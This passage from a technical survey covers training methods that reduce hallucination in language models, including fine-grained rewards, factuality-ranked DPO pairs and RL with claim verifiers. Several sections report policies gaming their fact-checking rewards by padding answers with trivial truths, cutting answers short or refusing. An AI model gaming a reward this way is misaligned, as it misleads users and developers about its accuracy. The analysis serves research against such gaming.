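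Some of these problems would remain even with better instructions. Hardly anyone has written a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source has little to support the true answer. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking sources that raters will find convincing. A quotation from one study can look conclusive to a rater who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate its result.

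The requirement to quote works especially poorly when someone asks for a source that doesn't exist, because no short quotation can show that there is no such paper. Raters who apply the rule strictly would mark down the honest reply, so a developer should give them a separate way to approve it.

### Marking the sentence that is wrong

An overall preference doesn't tell the policy which part of an answer was wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to mark the errors in a single answer, using supplied Wikipedia passages as the authority. They trained three reward models on the results:

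- The relevance model judges each sub-sentence, a stretch of text between commas or semicolons, for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.
- The factual model judges each sentence for claims that the passages contradict or don't support.
- The completeness model judges the whole answer for missing information.

The reward for the token $a_t$, written after the text $s_t$, combines all three:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

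Reward model $k$ divides the answer into $L_k$ segments, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each segment's reward is added at its last token. The relevance and factual models give +1 for no error and −1 for an error, while the completeness model gives a score. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the KL penalty on each token.

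In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer wrongly says that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. An ordinary reward model might score the whole answer −0.35. This penalizes both sentences, and the policy can learn which one was wrong only from many other samples. With separate rewards for each sentence's relevance and factual accuracy, the false sentence gets 0.3 and −0.5, a total of −0.2, while the true one gets 0.3 and 0.5, a total of 0.8.

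The timing of rewards matters because PPO credits each token only with rewards that arrive at or after it. A penalty at the end of the first sentence therefore cannot count against the second. It does affect earlier text, but in the settings Wu and colleagues chose, the credit fades by 5% per token, so an unexpected reward 60 tokens later counts for only about 5% of its value. For the ordinary reward, which arrives only at the end of the response, a fade of 1% per token worked best, so a reward 60 tokens later still counts for more than half its value.

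The following scores come from the reward models themselves.

| | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| RLHF on overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| RLHF on the three rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These scores favour the last policy because it was trained on the same reward models. But people who checked answers to 200 questions also found that it made the fewest factual errors. Ordinary preference training reduced factual errors too, in this case with raters who could see the passages. On overall quality, raters preferred the three-reward policy in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 24.5%, with the rest tied.

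Wu and colleagues then removed one reward model at a time. Training with only the relevance and completeness rewards made the model less factual, lowering the share of sentences free of factual errors on development questions from 73.5% before reinforcement learning to 64.0%. Training with all three rewards raised it to 82.5%. Without the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 tokens to 179 because the model copied large parts of the passages.

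As the relevance weight fell from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2, the average answer grew from 75 to 99 to 110 tokens, and the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 82% to 86%. The longer answers were more accurate, probably because the extra text came from the passages. A model writing from memory has no passages to copy, so its longer answers shouldn't be expected to be more accurate.

The factual reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. This is only about 10 percentage points better than approving every sentence, since 68% of the sentences in its training data had no error. But it did catch more than 80% of the invented or mistaken details in direct answers to the question.

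### Correcting the answer instead of ranking it

Raters can also check a model's description of an image just by looking at the picture. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), raters rewrote the hallucinated segments of each answer and left the rest alone. They corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts, changing an average of 2.65 segments per answer. In each training pair, the corrected answer was marked as better than the original.

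The two answers in each pair are nearly identical in length and tone, so the model can't learn to please raters by writing more or sounding surer. The training method is a variant of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected tokens, $y_c$, over the unchanged ones, $y_u$:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \quad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|.$$

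Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. If a rater changes 8 tokens of an 80-token answer, those tokens make up 10% of the text but carry 36% of the weight.

People then checked answers to 146 test prompts. The share with an invented or wrongly described object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the paper's headline reduction of 34.8%. The share with any hallucination fell proportionally less, from 74.7% to 55.5%.

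Half of the fall in the overall rate came before Yu and colleagues used the corrections. They first fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a set of questions about images with short answers written by people. That step reduced the rate to 65.1% but didn't reduce object errors. The extra weight on corrected tokens added little, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%, a difference of about three answers.

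They also report that 200 corrections worked about as well as 2,200 rankings from another project. But the rankings were of answers from a different model, which could account for part of the gap.

Using this method for citations would require more care. Raters can see how to correct an error about a photograph by looking at it, but they may have to search for a real paper to replace an invented reference. Even if they find one, the model may never have learned that paper, and the correction could then train it to cite sources it hasn't learned. It is probably safer to delete the reference or replace it with "I don't know of a source."

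### Giving the reward model the facts

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents LLaVA-RLHF, an image-describing model trained using 10,000 human comparisons that cost $3,000. Raters chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties.

The raters could see the image well, but the reward model often failed to detect when an answer described things that weren't in it. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model five captions that people had written for the same image, both in training and when it scored new answers. If an answer mentions two people and a bowl in a picture of a dog, the captions provide evidence against the answer. In the QuALITY experiment, by contrast, the reward model did not receive the story.

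| 7-billion-parameter model | Hallucination benchmark (higher is better) | General helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 1.8 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| RLHF with added facts | 2.1 | 94.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the model look more helpful without reducing hallucination, which Sun and colleagues attribute to longer answers. The version with added facts, including captions, improved on both measures. But it also penalized length and wrong answers to questions with a known answer. Sun and colleagues did not test the captions separately, so the gain can't be credited to them alone. The hallucination benchmark has only 96 questions, and short or evasive answers can score high on it.

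For text, the equivalent would be to show the reward model the pages an answer is based on. The reward model could then detect contradictions, but it might also penalise true details that the pages leave out.

### What the checking costs

Nakano and colleagues' comparisons took about ten minutes each, so the full set would take about 3,600 hours. Their labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's labelers, who had no quotations. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but giving labelers evidence apparently doesn't make it easy for them to agree on an overall verdict.

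Asking raters smaller questions seems to help. In Wu and colleagues' study, two raters agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences, and on completeness for 85% of answers. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers with one another. Raters in both tasks had a human-written answer for reference, which real projects usually lack, so both tasks may take longer in practice.

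All three text projects chose their raters carefully. Menick and colleagues kept only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of test judgements, and 24 of the first 100 candidates passed. Wu and colleagues picked 15 workers from about 70 applicants. Five contractors produced about half of OpenAI's WebGPT data. Feedback from ordinary users would be much noisier, but with a small pool, the reward model learns the habits of a few people.

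Even careful raters cannot check some claims. Menick and colleagues note that a rater would need a list of every US president's occupations to confirm that none was ever an AI researcher. Other claims can be supported only by combining several sources, or concern matters on which experts disagree. A developer can have raters mark all of these as uncheckable, but must then decide whether the reward counts uncheckable claims as errors.

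### AI help for raters, and current practice

Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggested helping raters through debate, in which a second model searches for evidence against the answer. If one model quotes a striking study, the other can quote the failed replications, and the rater sees both. Neither team tried this, and none of the five projects measured whether help from an AI made raters more accurate.

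An assistant could find and read the cited work, as the automatic judge in *HalluHard* does, then show the rater the relevant passage and leave the verdict to the rater. If the assistant also gave a verdict, raters might adopt its mistakes.

A developer can test an assistant that helps raters check claims by planting known errors in a set of answers, including some that the assistant misses. The developer should then compare how well raters alone, raters with the assistant, and the assistant alone catch the errors. If raters miss errors with the assistant that they catch without it, the assistant is doing harm. If the assistant does as well alone as with a rater, the rater's time is better used elsewhere.

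Parts of the older designs are still in use. Chatbots with web search open pages and cite them, much as WebGPT did. GopherCite's stricter rule, that answers must quote their sources, would still be useful because a model can't copy a passage from a paper it hasn't opened. Developers still train on pairs of better and worse answers, as in the DPO stage of OLMo 3.

The role of people has changed more, because language models now do much of the comparing. Claim-by-claim checking continues mainly in automatic tools such as VeriScore and the *HalluHard* judge, and people still have to test how accurate these tools are.

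## Preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy

Human raters need minutes to check an answer, so some developers have an automatic fact-checker rank the answers instead. They sample several answers to each prompt, score the facts in each one, label the more accurate answer as preferred, and train on the pairs with DPO. This remedy takes the least compute because the fact-checking happens only once, before training.

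### One round of training

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues developed the approach that later work followed. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people from Llama-1-7B. They scored every biography with FActScore, using GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a smaller model to check them against the person's Wikipedia article. Each person's ten biographies make 45 pairs, ranked by score, so the full set could contain 13,320 pairs, minus any ties. They first fine-tuned the model on the sampled biographies and then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

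For a prompt $x$, a more accurate answer $y_w$ and a less accurate one $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big], \qquad g_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The terms $g_w$ and $g_l$ measure how far the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability relative to the reference model. Multiplied by $\beta$, they replace the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both terms are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes $y_w$ about 150 times more likely and $y_l$ about 150 times less likely. Then $g_w$ is 5 and $g_l$ is −5, the outer bracket is $\log\sigma(1)$, and the loss falls to 0.31. Over a 200-token answer, a factor of 150 is a change of only about 2.5% per token.

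### Why ranking by precision shortens answers

Say answer A makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and answer B makes 16, 12 of them supported. Ranking by factual precision places A above B, 0.90 to 0.75, although B contains three more supported claims.

The loss treats each answer as a whole, so it pushes down B's twelve true claims along with its four false ones, and it pushes up A's one false claim. The wrong facts vary from pair to pair, but the preferred answer is often shorter, because leaving out doubtful claims raises precision. The policy can learn to write shorter answers more easily than it can learn the facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) gives this explanation for DPO's much shorter answers. To counter this, it keeps a pair only if the precisions differ by more than 0.1 and the lengths by no more than 10%. If length is proportional to the number of claims, A is 37.5%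 shorter than B, so the filter would drop the pair.

A developer can also switch the score to F1 at K, which gives credit for supported claims up to a target number $K$. A and B tie at $K = 11$. B scores higher at any larger target, such as 0.75 to 0.69 at $K = 16$, and training on the pair then teaches the model to write more.

### Scoring against Wikipedia or by the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues compared two ways of scoring claims, on biographies and on questions about medical conditions. The table cells give the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer.

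| | SFT only | DPO, scored against Wikipedia | DPO, scored by confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1-7B, biographies | 13.8, 12.2 | 14.8, 3.8 | 10.6, 2.9 |
| Llama-1-7B, medical | 10.8, 6.3 | 10.9, 4.5 | 12.3, 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 12.2, 5.2 | 17.1, 2.0 | 11.3, 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 11.8, 6.8 | 12.5, 3.5 | 11.4, 4.8 |

With Wikipedia as the reference, ranking by precision reduced the number of wrong facts in every row but did not always reduce the number of correct ones. Llama-1's biographies shrank from about 26 facts to 19, but nearly all the lost facts were false. The tests covered only 59 people and 50 conditions. GPT-4 judged the tuned Llama-1's answers less conversational than the SFT model's on 31 of 40 questions (77.5%).

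Scoring by confidence needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. The question has to be specific, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might split the answers between the cello and basketball.

This score measures how consistently the model repeats an answer, which is a problem when the model is confidently wrong. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital in 18 of 20 replies, the claim scores 0.9. A true claim that appears in 12 of 20 replies scores 0.6, so the error ranks higher. The score also doesn't require the claim to match the largest group of replies. A sentence correctly naming Canberra produces the same question and also scores 0.9, so these pairs can't teach the model to replace Sydney with Canberra. They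 mainly steer it away from subjects on which its replies vary.

The results fit this account fairly well. In three of the table's four rows, confidence scoring reduced both wrong and correct facts. In the remaining row, Llama-1 on medical questions, wrong facts rose from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer. Tian and colleagues didn't test whether confident mistakes caused that rise.

### FLAME: separate treatment for requests that need facts

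Biographies are a convenient test because accuracy is nearly all that matters in them. A chatbot also has to write stories and give advice. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make Llama-2 70B more factually accurate without making it worse at those other tasks.

Lin and colleagues first found that ordinary SFT had already made the model less accurate. The pretrained model, given five worked examples, scored 53.1 on biographies under FActScore. After SFT on 3,200 requests with human-written answers, it scored 44.7. Correct facts per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, but wrong ones nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8. They attribute the drop to facts in the human answers that the model didn't know, though the model had also learned to write longer answers.

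FLAME therefore has the SFT model classify each request as needing facts ("Please give me a brief history of coffee") or not ("Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon"). For requests that need facts, the pretrained model generates the answers used in SFT. The other requests keep their human-written answers. In the DPO stage, the model trains on pairs ranked by helpfulness for every request. For requests that need facts, it also trains on a pair made of the answers with the highest and lowest factual precision, unless the two differ too much in helpfulness.

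The win rates below come from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, with the second row as the opponent.

| Training | Biographies: FActScore | Correct, wrong facts | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1, 26.8 | 27.1% |
| … then DPO for helpfulness | 42.3 | 24.6, 35.0 | 50.0% |
| … then DPO for facts only | 47.1 | 19.8, 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 19.9, 19.5 | 29.1% |
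| … then DPO for helpfulness | 46.3 | 24.0, 28.7 | 50.4% |
| … then DPO for both (full FLAME) | 47.9 | 25.9, 28.5 | 51.2% |

Full FLAME beats the standard pipeline by 5.6 points on biographies with no loss of helpfulness. Changing the SFT data accounts for four of those points, and the factual pairs add only 1.6. The pairs partly offset the harm from helpfulness training, but the final model is still less precise than its own SFT checkpoint. They help more on the AlpacaEval requests that need facts, where they raise the score from 43.9 to 48.7.

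Training on factual pairs alone made biographies about 5% shorter than the SFT model's and eliminated much of the gain in helpfulness. Using factual pairs for every request, without the classifier, also reduced helpfulness. It raised biography precision by 1.8 points but lowered the win rate by 4.9.

### Labelling sentences

Two later methods also label the individual sentences.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, replaced DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO needs only a good or bad label for each text rather than pairs, so it can be applied to single sentences. An answer counts as good if its F1 at 100 is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as good only if the evidence supports all its claims. Huang and Chen trained for three rounds, sampling new answers each time, and mixed in general preference data. Each run took one to two hours on four GPUs.

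On LongFact, the F1 score of their Gemma-2B model rose from 61.7 to 86.5, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, rose from 4.4 to 5.7 out of 10. The F1 gain came almost entirely from length, since claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135 while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Multiplying these averages suggests that unsupported claims rose from about 15 to 28 per answer. The target of 100 claims had the same effect as a high $K$ has on answers A and B. Llama-3-8B already wrote about 120 claims per answer, so it had less room to add more, and its precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5%.

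Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, kept the pairs and changed what counts in the loss. Writing $s_i$ for a sentence and leaving out the text before it, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes

$$\beta \sum_{\substack{s_i \in y_w \\ \text{correct}}} \log\frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{\substack{s_j \in y_l \\ \text{wrong}}} \log\frac{\pi(s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j)}.$$

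If every claim in A and B had its own sentence, training would raise the probability of A's nine true sentences and lower the probability of B's four false ones. The loss would exclude A's false sentence and B's twelve true ones.

Mask-DPO trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions, using sentence labels from a model called ANAH-v2. As judged by ANAH-v2, the share of correct sentences on new questions rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO on the same labels. On biographies, a task not used in training, FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Wrong facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Masking stops training from directly lowering the probability of true sentences, but the pairs still reward precision, so the model can still gain by writing less.

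### F-DPO: correcting preferences that people already gave

Existing preference data contains many pairs in which the winner is the less accurate answer. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, describe a method, F-DPO, that repairs such data. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains a hallucination. Where the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then subtracts a margin inside the loss:

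$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w,$$

where $m$ is the difference $g_w - g_l$ from the DPO loss. After the swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, in which case the loss is ordinary DPO.

The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100, a very large margin. In ordinary DPO, a pair's effect on the policy update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, so it shrinks as the model learns the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.7% of its maximum by $m = 50$, but with the margin it is still at 99.3%. F-DPO therefore keeps updating the policy on factual pairs long after DPO would have almost stopped, and it moves the policy further from the reference model.

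The training set had 45,000 pairs, some with deliberately corrupted answers. GPT-4o-mini scored each trained model's answers out of 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. On Qwen3-8B, F-DPO cut the hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084. Ordinary DPO cut it to 0.302, swapping alone to 0.280 and the margin alone to 0.150, so the margin accounted for most of the reduction. F-DPO also raised the helpfulness score from 4.8 to 7.1. Across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five, which supports the claim that uncorrected preferences can encourage fabrication. F-DPO lowered the rate in six and raised it in the other, Gemma-2-2B, from 0.098 to 0.116.

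### Do the gains survive a different scorer?

F-DPO's headline result is the most doubtful on this point, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the answers. Its factuality scores also reflected more than factual accuracy. In one example from the paper, it gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that complied with a request to break an agency's encryption and 9 to a refusal, citing the law and ethics. Some of the fall from 0.424 may therefore reflect more frequent refusals. On AlpacaEval, with the same grader, the Qwen3-8B rate was only 0.017 before training, and F-DPO raised it to 0.030 while helpfulness fell from 8.2 to 8.0. However, Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the grader's scores and human ratings on a sample.

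Mask-DPO's gain also shrinks when a different evaluator is used. Its score rose by 28 points under ANAH-v2, the evaluator used to choose its training pairs. On the same test questions, its FActScore rose by 6.2 points, from 19.4% to 25.6%.

Tian and colleagues have the best evidence for this method. People they paid to check Llama-1's answers found that accuracy rose after training on these pairs, from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The checkers and the automatic scorer both used Wikipedia articles, so the result confirms the scorer's judgments but doesn't test them against another source.

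The source used to check claims can affect measured precision more than the training method does. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained FLAME and FactAlign on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with VeriScore, which relies on web search. Neither method improved significantly on the untrained model. On biographies, the untrained model's precision was 35.1%, against 33.8% for FLAME and 34.3% for FactAlign, and FLAME's answers contained 15% fewer claims. Checking the claims against Wikipedia instead lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, with small adapters and reduced budgets, so a full-scale run might do better. When they tested FactAlign's released model, it beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1, compared with the 7.3 reported in the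 FactAlign paper, and made 19% fewer unsupported claims.

### New topics and other tasks

Some of the benefit carries over to new topics. Huang and Chen trained on 19 topics and tested on 19 others. Adding factual data to general preference data gained 7 points on the topics it covered and 4 on the rest. Gu and colleagues found that spreading the same number of questions over more topics improved the score. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

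Improving accuracy on a new kind of task is harder. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models with DPO on about 2,700 pairs of biographies and tested them on other tasks. The first two rows of the table give FActScore and the others give accuracy, all in percent.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 82.1 → 87.4 | 86.4 → 91.9 |
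| Open-ended factual requests | 60.4 → 62.4 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
| Short questions about people | 68.1 → 65.1 | 74.3 → 70.2 |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0 → 36.2 | 82.9 → 56.0 |

The last row is directly relevant to fabricated citations, because a request for a study that doesn't exist has a false premise. Llama-3 got much worse at spotting false premises and Llama-2 got better, so a developer can't predict from the biography score whether this ability will improve or decline.

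Yuan and colleagues found that training changed Llama-2's word choices less than a third as often on open-ended requests as on biographies, and concluded that what the model learned from biographies had mostly failed to transfer. More biography pairs didn't help. Adding pairs about single facts, in which the model had judged the same statement both true and false, brought Llama-3's false-premise accuracy back up to 67.3%, still well below its starting point.

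A developer could instead collect pairs from the domain where the model will be used. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tried this with automatically labelled data on summarisation, helpfulness and safety. This method substantially reduced the loss of performance in the new domain but made the model's answers less varied.

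### Larger models

Tian and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, and neither Mask-DPO nor F-DPO trained models above 14 billion. The main evidence at 70 billion comes from FLAME, and Amatya and colleagues reproduced only part of its results. In their reproduction, FLAME again beat the standard pipeline on biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. They could not reproduce the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness, finding a win rate of 37.7% instead of the published 51.2%. They had to replace unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, which may explain part of the gap.

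FLAME's DPO stage slightly lowered biography precision, from 49.5 to 47.9 in the original and from 54.6 to 54.2 in the reproduction. A developer with a large model should probably fix the SFT data before creating factual preference pairs.

### What a fixed set of answers misses

DPO trains on pairs of answers the model gave before training. As the policy changes, it makes new mistakes that no pair covers, and the old pairs describe mistakes it may no longer make. Huang and Chen found that a second pass through the same data made results worse. FactAlign reached an F1 of 77.1 after one round and 86.5 after three, but each new round also added new prompts, so the gain can't be attributed to fresh answers alone.

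The answers also need to come from the model being trained. When Gu and colleagues took the pairs from a different model, Mask-DPO's score fell from 77.5% to 59.4%. When they let the model read a reference document while writing the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, the trained model scored only 39.4%, ten points below the untrained one.

Lin and colleagues saw the same thing in a pilot with Llama-2 7B. Biographies the model wrote with retrieved documents scored 55.4 under FActScore, against 39.1 for those it wrote from memory. Training the model with DPO to prefer the retrieval-based biographies over its own lowered its score to 23.5, with 35 wrong facts per biography. When both answers in each pair came from the model's own memory, DPO raised the score to 41.6. As with SFT on unknown facts, the model probably learned to imitate the detail of a researched answer without knowing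 the facts behind it.

Sampling new answers every round keeps the pairs current, but the developer has to fact-check each new set. The developer can go further and compute the reward during training, scoring every answer as the policy produces it.

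## Checking each claim during reinforcement learning

For long answers, one round of online reinforcement learning with a fact-checker works like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, usually from memory.
2. A second model splits each answer into atomic claims.
3. A verifier compares each claim with retrieved text and decides whether the text supports it.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward for the training algorithm, usually GRPO.

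The policy has no access to the evidence, so it can only learn which kinds of claim tend to pass the fact-checker. Training will also reinforce any other way of passing. In DPO, the fact-checker's weaknesses affect one fixed set of preference pairs, but during reinforcement learning, training can exploit them again with each new batch of answers.

### Raising the score without fixing an error

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports eight. The table shows the scores for this answer and three changed versions of it under three simple rewards. $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims.

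| Answer | Precision, $F/T$ | Smoothed precision, $F/(T+1)$ | 1 only if every claim passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 8 of 10 supported | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Ten trivial truths added, 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Both errors deleted, 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 |
| One safe claim kept, 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

Padding the answer with trivial truths halves its error rate without fixing either error. The all-or-nothing reward does not increase with padding, but it is the same for the single safe claim as for the full corrected answer. Smoothed precision is lower for the single claim, but it increases with padding.

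Researchers have seen both problems in training. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes policies that dilute their errors with correct but low-value statements, and others that shorten their answers to avoid penalties. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the shortening. Their reward for long answers was

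$$r = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}},$$

where $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if a reference text supports every claim and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{format}}$ penalises garbled or repetitive text. They added $p_{\text{density}}$ to discourage brevity. It is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 0 for a rich one.

The density penalty is much smaller than the penalty for an error. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, a bare one-claim answer receives an average reward of 0.75. A rich answer averages 0.77 with five claims and 0.74 with six, so adding the sixth claim makes it score lower than the bare answer.

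The next table shows the average number of supported and unsupported claims per answer, calculated by multiplying the published claim counts by the published accuracy. The questions in FACTS Grounding are about a supplied document, and the biographies come from FActScore.

| | MiMo-7B before | MiMo-7B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Grounding | 12.1, 2.1 | 5.1, 0.3 | 7.1, 1.4 | 3.9, 0.3 |
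| LongFact | 19.7, 3.6 | 14.5, 1.4 | 20.3, 2.3 | 14.3, 0.4 |
| Biographies | 3.8, 15.9 | 3.1, 8.2 | 4.8, 11.8 | 6.1, 1.9 |

On LongFact, each model made five or six fewer supported claims per answer after training, and about two fewer unsupported ones. The tradeoff was much better on biographies, where the models had mostly been making things up. Part of that improvement came from refusals, since the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography requests and MiMo-7B about 20%.

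Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers detailed. In the first, a language model compared each answer with one from the untrained model and rewarded the more informative one. This hardly raised the number of claims, probably because the judge marked down the untrained model's longer answers for their errors. The second method rewarded the policy for matching the untrained model's claim count. Answers got longer, but this method had the lowest accuracy of the three.

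### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from Meta, gives the policy credit for usefulness as well as accuracy. For an answer $y$ in the required format, the reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is smoothed precision. The second rewards detail, but adds less for each additional supported claim. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model. Badly formatted answers get a reward of −1.

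The third term is meant to keep the policy's answers relevant to the question. In an early run, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes was. The response identified him as an immigration attorney, included a caveat that the model had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. It scored high on both precision and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

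They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported, unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5, 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0, 10.1 | 43.5% |
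| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3, 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0, 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8, 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2, 17.0 | 45.7% |

The third row has the highest precision but the worst answers. The researchers found that these answers contained general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term reversed this, though precision was 1.6 points lower than with the precision-only reward.

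The paper's main model is in the fourth row and gets no reward for detail. It still made more supported claims than the untrained model. One possible reason is the "+1" in the denominator. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that an answer whose claims are all supported earns only 0.5 if it makes one claim and 0.95 if it makes twenty.

The relevance term doesn't remove the incentive to pad. In the ten-claim example, adding ten trivial true claims raises smoothed precision by 0.13, more than the 0.1 the policy could lose on relevance. Before relevance is counted, with the detail weight $\lambda = 0.1$, the padded answer scores 1.15 and the answer with both errors deleted scores 1.11. At $\lambda = 0.01$, deleting the errors scores higher, 0.91 to 0.89. These scores are consistent with the last two rows of the table, where the heavier detail term brings the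 win rate back below 50%.

The researchers also trained the same starting model with DPO on pairs ranked by precision. The DPO model reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Online training therefore outperformed DPO mainly in helpfulness, and much of that advantage may come from the relevance term, which was not used to rank the DPO pairs.

### One verdict for the whole answer

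Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, dropped partial credit. They take real user prompts and collect up to ten web pages for each one before training. During training, a program picks the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and Qwen3-32B reads the answer and the passages together. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

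The verifier checks the whole answer in one pass without extracting claims, so it runs two to four times faster than a VeriScore reward, which checks each claim separately. Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and stop training if the model's score on any general benchmark drops by more than 10%.

The binary reward cut the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a VeriScore reward and 66.9% for DPO. The paper elsewhere gives a starting rate of 61.9%, so the levels are uncertain, but it puts the relative reduction at about 40%. The score on AlpacaEval, the test of general requests, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore. On short questions, the binary reward reduced wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%, mostly because the model abstained more.

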